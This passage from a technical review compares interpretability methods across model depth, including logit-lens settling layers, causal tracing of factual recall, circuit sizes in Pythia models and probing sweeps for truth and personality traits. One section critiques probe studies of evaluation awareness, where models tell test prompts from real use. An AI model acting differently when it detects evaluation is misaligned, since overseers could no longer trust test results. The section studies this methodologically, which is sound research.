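| Token the model goes on to predict | Model | Layer where it first ranks top | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B | about 5 | 0.16 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B | about 20 | 0.63 |
| First token of a three-token fact | Pythia-6.9B | about 27 | 0.84 |
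| Second token of the same fact | Pythia-6.9B | about 20 | 0.63 |
| Third token of the same fact | Pythia-6.9B | about 12 | 0.38 |

The early result for determiners may be partly automatic. If the lens predicts "the" for almost everything at layer 1, it will be right whenever the model's final prediction is "the", even though the model has not yet used the context. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they recorded the last time the token reached the top instead of the first time, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation. They also trained a version of the lens that updated a thousand times less often on the most frequent token, and that token still dominated the early predictions.

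These differences within one model are larger than most differences between models. A large model tested on factual questions may seem to have a greater effective depth than a small model tested on ordinary prose only because it has fewer determiners to predict.

On multiple-choice questions, the same models first moved the valid options, such as A to D, into the top ranks, usually within the first half of their layers, and then chose between them in the remaining layers. The order of these two steps is easier to transfer than the layer where either one ends, since a deeper model could keep the order but use a different share of its layers for each step.

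*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applied the overlap measure to 16 models answering questions about tables. The ratios ranged from 0.67 for a 36-layer Qwen3 model to 0.94 for a 48-layer one. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the measure gave layer 57, compared with layer 61 in Hu and colleagues' results on HellaSwag. Both studies used the same model and threshold, so most of that gap probably comes from differences in the text or in how they averaged over tokens.

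The trend with depth also differed between families. In Llama models with 16, 28 and 32 layers, the ratio fell from 0.88 to 0.82 to 0.78, but in Qwen 2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers it stayed between 0.89 and 0.92. The first drop in the Llama ratio is smaller than one layer of the 16-layer model, and Meta pruned and distilled the two smaller models, so the Llama results are weak evidence that depth lowers the ratio.

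Wang and colleagues also report that the KL measure gave a later layer for tables than for GSM8K in five of seven models. One model tied. If the task made no difference, at least five of the six untied models would show a later layer for tables 11% of the time. Fine-tuning may matter as much as the task. On GSM8K, the KL measure gave layer 29 for Llama-3.1-8B but layer 23 for TAMA, a table-tuned Llama-family model that also has 32 layers.

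### Late layers and generated answers

Across 132 base models, Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted benchmark performance even after they controlled for the widths of the residual stream and the MLPs. This is evidence that the "refinement" in the second half of a model matters. Late layers could also matter more when a model generates a long solution than when it reads text, because each token it writes becomes input for the next step.

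In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied the tokens that reasoning models generate on hard maths and science questions. They counted a token as settled at the first layer where the logit lens's distribution came within a fixed distance of the final distribution, then calculated the share of tokens that settled in the last 15% of layers. In one example, function words settled early, while answers and the numbers after an equals sign settled late, much as in Gupta and colleagues' results.

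Responses with a larger share of late-settling tokens tended to be more accurate. Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five groups by this share and correlated it with the groups' accuracy, for eight model variants on four benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.69, and 30 of the 32 correlations were positive. With only five points, a correlation must reach 0.88 to be significant at the usual 0.05 level, so many of the individual results are weak. The consistent direction is better evidence, although six of the eight variants are the same two models at different reasoning settings.

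One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-70B, has the 80-layer architecture of Llama 3.3 70B. Its correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.97, so the association is not confined to shallow models. The correlations do not show that work in the late layers makes answers more accurate. A response with more calculation and less filler would have more late-settling tokens even if the model processed each kind of token the same way in every response.

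These results limit what a researcher can infer from effective depth. Late layers may contribute little to future tokens through the residual stream and still determine which token the model writes next. On a long problem, a wrong number at one step can make every later step wrong. An average effective depth of 0.7 would not reveal this risk if the few tokens that determine the answer settle at 0.95.

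### A fixed fraction or a fixed number of layers

Lombardo and colleagues' sweep is the best test of how these boundaries move with depth. They took the tuned lens's correction matrix at each layer, found the directions it changed most, and measured how similar those directions were in neighbouring layers. The similarity rose, stayed roughly level and then fell, marking three phases. In the last phase, the layers' outputs grew as much as tenfold and the logit lens began to work, ranking the model's final prediction first at 30–50% of positions.

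On average, the last phase took up 21% of a model's depth. If that fraction were fixed, the phase would gain about 0.21 layers for every layer added to the model. It gained none in the Qwen 2.5 models and 0.11 in the OLMo 2 models. Most of the added layers went into the middle phase. The last phase therefore follows the same-distance rule in Qwen 2.5 and falls between the two rules in OLMo 2.

A last phase of seven layers, for example, would begin at a relative depth of 0.75 in a 28-layer model and 0.91 in an 80-layer one. The evidence for a constant length is limited, since Qwen 2.5 has at most four depths in this size range and the estimated boundaries moved by one to three layers when the settings changed. The method also looks for one boundary in each half of the model, so it would always place the last phase in the second half.

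Some measures in Hu and colleagues' table support the same conclusion. The cosine change leaves 10 or 11 layers after the boundary in the 28-layer models and 20 in the deeper ones, which is much closer to a fixed fraction than to a fixed distance. The overlap measure leaves between 1 and 4 layers at every depth. This fits the same-distance rule better when extrapolating from the 1.5B model, but when extrapolating from the 7B model, the two rules' predictions differ by less than two layers even at 64 layers. Boundaries this close to the output therefore do little to distinguish the rules.

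The finding that transfers best is that layers after roughly the middle contribute less to the processing of future tokens and work more on the current prediction. This holds in Llama models with 32 to 126 layers, and a weaker form holds in Qwen 3. No single fraction of depth at which the answer forms has comparable support. In an 80-layer model, the ratios in the table would put that point anywhere from layer 47 to layer 78. Reading every layer with the logit lens takes only one forward pass per prompt, so a researcher with access to the deep model's activations can measure the point directly for the tokens of interest instead of estimating it from a shallower model.

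## Patching activations: where causal effect concentrates

A lens shows where an answer becomes readable, but the model may not use the activations at that layer to produce it. Activation patching can test whether it does. In the best-known layerwise result from this method, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to conclude that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts while the model processes the last token of the subject's name (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*).

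### Tracing one fact

Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the researcher saves the residual stream at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about.
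3. In the restored run, the noise stays in place, but one saved vector replaces its corrupted counterpart at a single token and layer. The model then computes everything else as usual.

Two differences in the probability of the right answer summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one vector brought it back to 0.4, that vector's indirect effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the total effect. Repeating this restoration for every token and layer gives a grid of indirect effects.

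Meng and colleagues averaged such grids over 1,000 factual prompts that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector had a large effect in two places. One was in the last layers at the prompt's final token, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. The other was at the subject's last token, where restoring layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the drop.

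To see which sublayers were responsible, they restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, peaking around layer 17, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the prompt's final token, where its effect peaked around layer 32.

Meng and colleagues then froze the MLPs at the last subject token in their corrupted state and restored the residual stream again. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, because the later MLPs could not process the restored vector. Restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before, so the MLPs in between seem to do the recall. They proposed that each of these MLPs adds remembered properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers carries the sum to the end of the prompt.

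They also conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact. If so, layer 17 would have no particular counterpart in a deeper model, as in the averaging account of depth.

Individual facts also differ from the average. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts individually in the 28-layer GPT-J, many had their strongest effect in layers 1–3 or 16–20, well away from the layers researchers usually edit.

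### The early site in other models

Meng and colleagues repeated the traces on GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J and the 44-layer GPT-NeoX. MLPs at the last subject token had a strong effect in all of them, but the peak layers differed between models.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) used the freezing test to identify layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J as the critical range, at relative depths of 0.11 to 0.29. Layer 17 of GPT-2 XL is at 0.35. Starting from that layer, the same-index rule predicts layer 17 in GPT-J. The same-fraction rule predicts layer 10, which is closer but still two layers past the range. The same-distance rule gives no layer, because layer 17 of GPT-2 XL has more layers above it than GPT-J has in total.

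This is a rough test because one figure is the centre of a peak, the other is a range from a different measurement, and the models differ in design. The three GPT-2 models, with 24, 36 and 48 layers, would make a fairer comparison. Meng and colleagues describe their traces as similar but do not test a rule for how the peaks' positions change between models.

They noticed that attention in the first layers mattered more in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. One explanation they offer is that shallower models have to gather the subject's name in only a layer or two. This is plausible for GPT-J but less so for GPT-NeoX, which has only four fewer layers than GPT-2 XL. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX also run attention and the MLP in parallel, which could matter more than depth.

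Newer models can show the same pattern, but in some it depends on the type of input. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found both the early and late sites in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether the prompt named the subject or showed it in an image. In three LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model, only the late site was active for images, although the underlying language models used early MLPs to recall facts from text. The early site can therefore disappear even when the number of layers stays the same.

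### Restoring ten layers at once

Restoring the output of a single MLP had almost no effect in GPT-2 XL, so the MLP results above come from restoring ten neighbouring MLPs together. A ten-layer window covers a very different fraction of the layers in each model.

| Model | Layers | Share of depth in a 10-layer window | Window with the same share as in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 42% | 5 layers |
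| GPT-J | 28 | 36% | 6 layers |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 28% | 7 or 8 layers |
| GPT-NeoX | 44 | 23% | 9 layers |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 21% | 10 layers |
| An 80-layer model | 80 | 13% | 17 layers |

If only one layer matters, every ten-layer window that contains it will show an effect, so the profile will have a plateau ten layers wide. This plateau would cover 42% of GPT-2 Medium but only 13% of an 80-layer model, so the computation would seem to occupy a much larger fraction of the shallow model's depth. Two peaks less than ten layers apart could also merge into one.

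The window also distorts the ends of the profile. Hase and colleagues point out that a ten-layer window centred on layer 5 of GPT-J restores layers 1 to 10, while one centred on layer 1 restores only layers 1 to 5 because there are no earlier layers. Layer 5 therefore tends to show a larger effect than layers 1 to 4, even if the important computation happens in layer 1. When they used smaller windows, clusters of peaks moved from layer 5 towards layer 1, and from layer 24 towards layer 28. Layers 1 to 4 make up 14% of GPT-J but only 5% of an 80-layer model, so this bias is another way a fixed window can make two models look different.

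Restoring a window of layers can also make an effect look more concentrated than restoring single layers does. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared restoring several MLPs together with summing the effects of restoring each one separately. In GPT-2 XL, the peak from restoring them together was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 and 1.59 times for 10. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. They suggest that restoring neighbouring layers together may stop corrupted information from passing between them, or that the layers may jointly perform a step that none can do alone.

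A result from patching a window of layers applies to the whole group, not specifically to the layer at its centre. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first, but each layer in a deeper model may contribute less, so its effect could be too small to detect. For comparisons across a model family, a reasonable compromise is to use windows that cover the same fraction of each model's layers, alongside the single-layer profiles.

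### Noise or a different subject

The corruption method also affects how sharply the causal effect peaks. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts so that they could replace the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise. In GPT-2 XL, adding noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was barely visible when the subject was replaced. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced subjects.

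The researchers suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that ordinary text does not. They tested the 12-layer GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". On normal prompts, the attention heads that copy the right name gave it an average of 0.58 of their attention. After the researchers added noise to the second "John", these heads split their attention between Mary (0.26) and John (0.21). Restoring the heads that guide these name-copying heads recovered the model's full preference for the right name when the researchers had swapped names, but only about half of it when they had added noise.

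Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the noise results are wrong. In some arithmetic tasks, replacing tokens gave the sharper peak. But a peak that is sharp under one method and weak under the other is poor evidence that a particular layer stores a fact.

Noise also makes models harder to compare because its strength has to suit each model's embeddings, so Meng and colleagues used different noise levels for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than in the original experiments, a model can still give the right answer. The total effect is then close to zero, and restoring a layer can recover almost nothing. A family sweep should therefore report each model's total effect as well as its layer profile.

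Even the importance of the last subject token depends partly on how researchers score the answer. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments with replaced subjects, the total effect at this token was 4.33 times the total at the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but 1.22 times when they measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers.

### Tracing and editing

If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, changing that layer's weights should be a good way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues based an editing method, ROME, on this idea. It treats the output matrix of one MLP as a memory that maps a vector for the subject (the key) to a vector for its properties (the value). To change the Space Needle's location to Paris in the model's memory, ROME finds a value that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix so that the subject's key produces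 this value, while disturbing other stored associations as little as possible.

ROME works well, but Hase and colleagues found that tracing does not predict where its edits succeed. They edited 652 facts at nine layers of GPT-J and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

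ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little for tracing to predict. Much of the variance probably came from the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL and with a wider tracing window.

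Many layers could store a given fact, and tracing may show only where it happens to be stored. An edit at another layer can still override it. So even if the traced layer carried over perfectly from GPT-J to an 80-layer model, it would not identify the best layer to edit. A researcher would have to try edits at several layers of the deeper model.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer another explanation. Using 2,000 prompts per model, they copied the subject's vectors from one layer into all later layers, so that the later layers could not change them. They found the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

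They next searched for a minimal set of layers that the subject's vectors had to pass through, while giving the other layers activations for a different subject. The set averaged about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. It skipped at least one layer in 33% of Llama's cases and 79% of Qwen's. An edit could therefore succeed by changing any necessary layer, even one that does not store the fact.

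When Hochman and colleagues extended the search into later layers, they found a different working set for more than 80% of facts. In Llama, these sets ended at layer 13.9 on average, or at layer 17.7 when the skipped layers received the subject's own earlier vectors instead of another subject's. The same model can therefore seem to finish recalling a fact at a relative depth of 0.14, 0.44 or 0.55, depending on the intervention. It's unclear whether the model ever uses the later sets without an intervention.

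The two models are also a poor test of the transfer rules. From Llama's layer 4.6, the same-fraction rule predicts layer 5.2 in Qwen and the same-distance rule predicts layer 8.6. Qwen's layer 8.0 is closer to the same-distance prediction, but the models come from different families and differ in depth by only four layers, so differences in training could easily explain the gap.

### Small models that do not know the fact

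Liu and colleagues tested whether groups of layers grow in proportion to depth by tracing six models from the Pythia family, with 6, 12, 16, 24, 32 and 36 layers, on the prompt "The space needle is in downtown". Only the deepest, Pythia-12B, gave a usable result, because the other five assigned almost no probability to "Seattle" even without noise.

Patching profiles are subject to a floor effect because the total effect cannot exceed the clean probability. If a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.002, corrupting the subject can lower it by at most 0.002. Restoring a layer can then recover almost nothing, so the profile is flat regardless of which layers matter. Dividing by the total effect does not help, because if the total effect is 0.001, a random change of 0.0005 will look like a layer that recovers half of that effect.

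Liu and colleagues found two groups of layers in Pythia-12B where restoring the stream recovered much of the answer. Restoring it worked at any of the subject's tokens in the earlier group and at "downtown" in the later one. They compared these groups with Meng and colleagues' plots for GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and GPT-2 XL, and concluded that the number of layers in each group grows roughly in proportion to the model's depth.

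The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The four models have 28, 36, 44 and 48 layers, so the deepest has only 1.7 times as many as the shallowest. A group that always filled a quarter of the model would have 7, 9, 11 and 12 layers, at most three away from a group that always had ten. A difference that small is hard to see in plots where the effect fades gradually. The models also come from several families, and the Pythia result depends on one prompt and one draw of noise.

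Counting the layers in a group has a further problem, because a restored residual stream contains everything that earlier layers wrote to it. Suppose layer 5 recalls the fact and attention does not read it until layer 15. Restoring the stream anywhere between them could recover the answer, even though only layer 5 did the recall. The length of the group would then reflect how long the information stayed useful at that token rather than how many layers produced it. Liu and colleagues interpret the uneven effects within each group as a sign that many layers hold noisy copies of the same information, but a single prompt is not enough to tell whether the unevenness would recur.

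Testing only facts that every model knows would avoid the floor effect but could leave few to test. Even GPT-J completed only 32.6% of the prompts correctly when Hase and colleagues selected their facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead sorts facts by their clean probability and compares models only within the same range, because effects tend to be more concentrated for facts that a model is confident about. The two types of model it compared recalled facts in the same place, but one had a weaker peak, and this difference remained in every range. The same approach would suit a family sweep, since larger models are often more confident.

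### Circuits across scale

Simpler tasks also reduce the problem, because small models can do them. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied four such tasks in Pythia models, including the one with John and Mary. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced the activations on all other connections with those from a corrupted prompt.

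Tigges and colleagues worked out how the circuit in the 12-layer Pythia-160M chooses between the two names. Some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others pass this on as a signal to avoid John, and a last group copies "Mary" to the output. Further heads directly lower the score of the repeated name. For each step, they then measured the expected heads' share of the effect of all heads that could have influenced it. The shares were generally above 50% in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads that directly affect the answer. The circuits differed slightly between models. For example, larger models used a type of head that Pythia-160M did not.

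The sequence of steps therefore transferred between models with 12 and 32 layers. The layers that performed each step were less stable, even within one model. Late in the training of Pythia-160M, a head in layer 5 lost its ability to continue sequences such as days of the week, while a head in layer 11, the last layer, became better at it. The function moved across half of the network without any change in the model's depth. A training run stopped at a different time could therefore have given a very different layer number for the same behaviour.

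The number of heads and MLPs in a circuit also tended to increase with parameter count, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 across the four tasks. Only one correlation reached the 0.81 needed for significance at the 0.05 level with six models. Parameter count is an awkward measure here because Pythia-1B has fewer layers and heads than Pythia-410M.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report figures that distinguish these measures. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models on a task that required copying a token from earlier in a random sequence. The last column below is the share of connections in the circuit multiplied by the number of possible connections.

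| Model | Layers | Possible connections | Share in the circuit | Connections in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 1,324 | 32.9% | about 440 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11,467 | 12.2% | about 1,400 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 10,009 | 9.4% | about 940 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 80,581 | 4.3% | about 3,500 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 80,581 | 2.6% | about 2,100 |

Circuits in deeper models have more connections, except in Pythia-1B, but make up a much smaller share of the network. Whether computation becomes more concentrated with depth therefore depends on whether circuit size is measured as a count or a share. The exact sizes are also uncertain because the researchers chose a separate cutoff for each model, and using the next higher or lower cutoff changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three.

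Circuits can differ even when the models compute the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search with rare and common tokens and with new samples of each, for 75 circuits in total. The circuits had different connections, but a circuit found with one group of tokens also worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the tests distinguished them.

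Their results also depended on how they evaluated a circuit. The stricter evaluation keeps only the selected connections. A common alternative keeps every outgoing connection from any head or MLP where a selected connection starts, and it raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. This could especially distort comparisons between shallow and deep models. A first-layer head has many more later components to connect to in a 24-layer model than in a 6-layer one, so the looser evaluation can add many more unselected connections to the deeper model's circuit.

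### Models beyond 48 layers

The models in these tracing and circuit studies have at most 48 layers. If the early site keeps its relative depth, GPT-J's layer 6 corresponds to about layer 17 of an 80-layer model, and GPT-2 XL's layer 17 to about layer 28. A researcher could locate the site directly with a moderate amount of compute. The procedure Liu and colleagues used tests all the tokens at one layer together, so tracing a prompt through 80 layers takes 80 batched runs.

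*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is much larger than GPT-2 XL but also has 48 layers. Its sweep selected layer 44, much later than the early site in GPT-2 XL. This doesn't necessarily mean that the early site has moved, because a search for the layer that best restores an answer could select one that helps write the output.

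Each layer of this model also contains many experts, so finding the right layer doesn't show which experts matter. In Qwen3, one expert in layer 44 repeatedly accounted for part of the recovered answer. In Mixtral, another mixture-of-experts model, the effect came from the selected group as a whole, not from any single expert.

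## Probing sweeps: the depth at which a concept is most readable

Researchers can use patching only to study behaviour that a model already produces, but a probe needs only labelled text, so they can easily run the same probe on every layer of many models. The resulting sweeps show no consistent trend in how the peak layer moves as models grow. For one concept it seems to jump from the last layers to the first, for another it stays near two thirds of the depth, and for another it follows no clear pattern.

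### Evaluation awareness in 11 models

The largest reported shift is in Manek's *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, which tests how well probes distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment (real-use) prompts, using 200 of each from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). Manek also asked each model directly which kind of prompt it was reading; guessing would be right half the time. The peak layers below are derived from the reported depths.

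| Model | Layers | Peak layer | Relative depth | AUROC at peak | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 24 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.711 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 27 | 0.96 | 0.791 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36 | 35 | 0.97 | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | about 16 | 0.56 | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.730 | 0.588 |
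| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 23 | 0.885 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 41 | 0.976 | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 14 | 0.304 | 0.586 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 6 | 0.375 | 0.873 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 12 | 0.43 | 0.694 | 0.515 |

Manek concludes that the layer where a concept is most readable moves from late to early as Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models grow. In Qwen 2.5 this is true only from 1.5B upwards, because the smallest model peaks a third of the way through its layers. Across all six sizes, the rank correlation between size and peak depth is −0.54. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that negative would occur about 15% of the time.

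Gemma 2 has only three sizes, and its peak moves later between 2B and 9B, then earlier at 27B. The 27B peak also has the lowest AUROC in the table. The two Llama 3.2 models peak near the middle and show no shift. Layer count cannot explain the whole pattern, since Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B both have 28 layers but peak about 11 layers apart.

With 200 items of each kind, an AUROC of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.025. If the errors of two layers have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.011, so layers within about 0.02 of the peak are statistically indistinguishable from it. Errors at the first and last layers are probably less correlated, and if they were independent the margin would be 0.07. Many layers may therefore be as good as the best one, but the paper reports only the peaks. Taking the highest score from up to 64 layers also inflates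 the reported scores. Searching the same grid of depths in every model would have equalised this bias.

### A peak before the first layer

The 14B model's peak, at layer 1, has a more basic problem. Manek measured the residual stream where each layer's attention reads it, so layer 1 is the token embeddings, before the model has computed anything. The 32B model's peak, at layer 2, is the output of a single layer.

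To build the probes, Manek used 203 pairs of synthetic prompts, each followed by an answer such as "A" or "B" that marked it as evaluation or deployment. The probe's direction at each layer is the average activation at the evaluation answers minus the average at the deployment answers. In the embeddings, the activation at an answer token depends only on which token it is. Suppose the answers are always A or B, with embeddings E(A) and E(B), and that A makes up a share p of the evaluation answers and q of the deployment answers. Then:

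direction = (p − q) × (E(A) − E(B))

The direction is the difference between two letters and contains no information about evaluation. Manek then rescales it to length 1, so even a tiny imbalance between p and q produces a full-strength probe. If each pair uses A for one answer and B for the other, some imbalance is certain because 203 is odd.

To score an SAD item, the probe projects every token onto this direction and averages the results. At layer 1, each token has the same score wherever it appears, so the probe is a weighted word count. Its AUROC of 0.754 shows that the evaluation and deployment items use different words, and that this difference happens to match the one between the two letters. It does not show that the 14B model recognises evaluations early. Smaller models' embeddings may contain a similar signal, but the signal would not be their peak if a later layer scored higher.

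The sign of the score is also a concern, because the direction points from deployment to evaluation while Manek's AUROC counts deployment as the positive class. A layer where the probe worked as designed would therefore score below 0.5, and a layer scoring 0.2 would separate the prompts as well as one scoring 0.8. Manek says the AUROC measures separability "up to polarity", but does not describe flipping scores below 0.5 before picking the maximum. Without that step, the search would miss layers that separate the prompts well in the intended direction.

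Manek checked whether the models had memorised the SAD items and found no sign of it, but that check would not detect a difference in wording. The method comes from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which probed all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B and compared the results with random directions and with classifiers based only on prompt length or special tokens. Running these baselines on all 11 models, along with a probe on the embeddings alone, would show how much the later layers add.

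### Format and token position

Evaluation prompts often look different from ordinary requests, so a probe can succeed at any depth by recognising their format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to tell benchmark questions from the opening messages of real conversations. When Devbunova rewrote the real messages as benchmark-style questions, the probes classified about 94% of them as evaluations. This figure varied by only 0.3 percentage points across five layers between layer 8 and the last, so a peak in such a profile would mean little.

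SAD scores can also depend on wording. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify SAD questions before and after neutral paraphrasing. The paraphrases significantly lowered accuracy in 13 of 36 models. This test used the models' answers instead of probes.

The peak can also depend on which token the probe reads. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), five of six models peaked in the middle or late layers when the probe read the last token of the prompt. For the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the probe separated the two kinds of prompt only in the first few layers and was near chance afterwards. The paper therefore also reports results for this model averaged over all the prompt's tokens. Researchers who mixed the two readouts when comparing models in a family could mistake an effect of the readout for a difference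 in peak depth.

### Truth in seven sizes of Qwen 2.5

A larger sweep of the same family gives a much steadier result. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 100,000 labelled examples to tell true statements from false ones, reading the last token at every layer. Each false statement was a true one with its answer replaced by an answer that was true for someone else. With 36,000 test statements, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.002.

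The last two columns start from the smallest model's best layer and apply two of the rules for transferring it.

| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Same-fraction prediction | Same-distance prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 0.67 | – | – |
| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 | 19 | 20 |
| 3B | 36 | 27 | 0.75 | 24 | 28 |
| 7B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 19 | 20 |
| 14B | 48 | 31 | 0.65 | 32 | 40 |
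| 32B | 64 | 45 | 0.70 | 43 | 56 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 53 | 72 |

The same-index rule fails badly because it predicts layer 16 for every model. The same-fraction rule works well for models with up to 64 layers. A straight line through the first six models has a slope of 0.71 and passes close to the origin, as that rule requires. The 72B model's best layer falls between the two predictions, and including it raises the slope to 0.82. One model is too little evidence to tell whether the peak starts to follow the output in very deep models.

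Across the six model sizes that both sweeps cover, truth is most readable at relative depths between 0.64 and 0.75, while the peak for evaluation awareness ranges from 0.02 to 0.97. These are different concepts, so the peak for one could shift with model size while the other stays stable. But the narrow range for truth makes it unlikely that large Qwen models generally process information at earlier relative depths.

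First-layer probes also performed very differently in the two sweeps. In Wu and Wei's, their AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60. The paired statements contain few vocabulary clues for a probe to use, and at that depth the model has had only one layer in which to copy information to the last token.

Wu and Wei also tested whether truth and five other safety-related properties become more readable because larger models have more layers. In three pairs of models with equal depth but different sizes, their all-layer probes made fewer errors on the larger model, by almost exactly the amount that parameter count predicted. Size can therefore make a property easier to read without added layers. Across families, layer count predicted the error of a left-out model less well than parameter count or width did.

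### Hallucinations and personality traits

The best layer for detecting false answers is much less consistent, even among models with the same number of layers. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) probed seven models just before they answered trivia questions. The best layers were at 9% and 45% of depth in two 12-layer models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and at 0% and 47% in two 24-layer Pythia models. In the other three models, they were at 25%, 59% and 85%.

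Weak signals probably explain much of this spread. Pythia-160M answered only 48 of 500 questions correctly, so its AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. Its reported AUROC before the answer began was 0.481, below chance, so the position of its best layer is probably noise.

Roy and colleagues caution that the 0% result, from the embeddings of Pythia-410M, could be an artefact. If all the prompts ended with the same token, its embedding would be identical for every question, so no probe could use it to separate right answers from wrong ones.

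Results for personality traits suggest the opposite. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) tested whether probes could assign questionnaire statements to the Big Five traits, such as extraversion. Accuracy rose quickly until about 20% of depth and then stayed high. Smaller and larger models in the same family had very similar accuracy at each relative depth.

This is weaker support for the same-fraction rule than it seems. The models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the larger Qwen model has fewer layers than the smaller one (28 instead of 36). The two Llama models have 28 and 32 layers, so 20% of depth is layer 5.6 in one and 6.4 in the other, and a fixed layer number would fit almost as well. With only 60 statements, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. This is precise enough to detect the early rise, which is large, but not to find a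 peak on a long plateau.

### Onset, plateau and peak

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different points on the profile. *Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) probed nine models with 18 to 40 layers on nine datasets covering facts, emotions and reasoning. It defined a "jumping point", the first layer where accuracy is at least 10% higher than at the layer before, and a "converging point", where accuracy changes by less than 3% from one layer to the next. Larger models tended to converge at an earlier relative depth, but in the Qwen family, convergence came later in larger models on a coin-flip reasoning task and fluctuated on film reviews.

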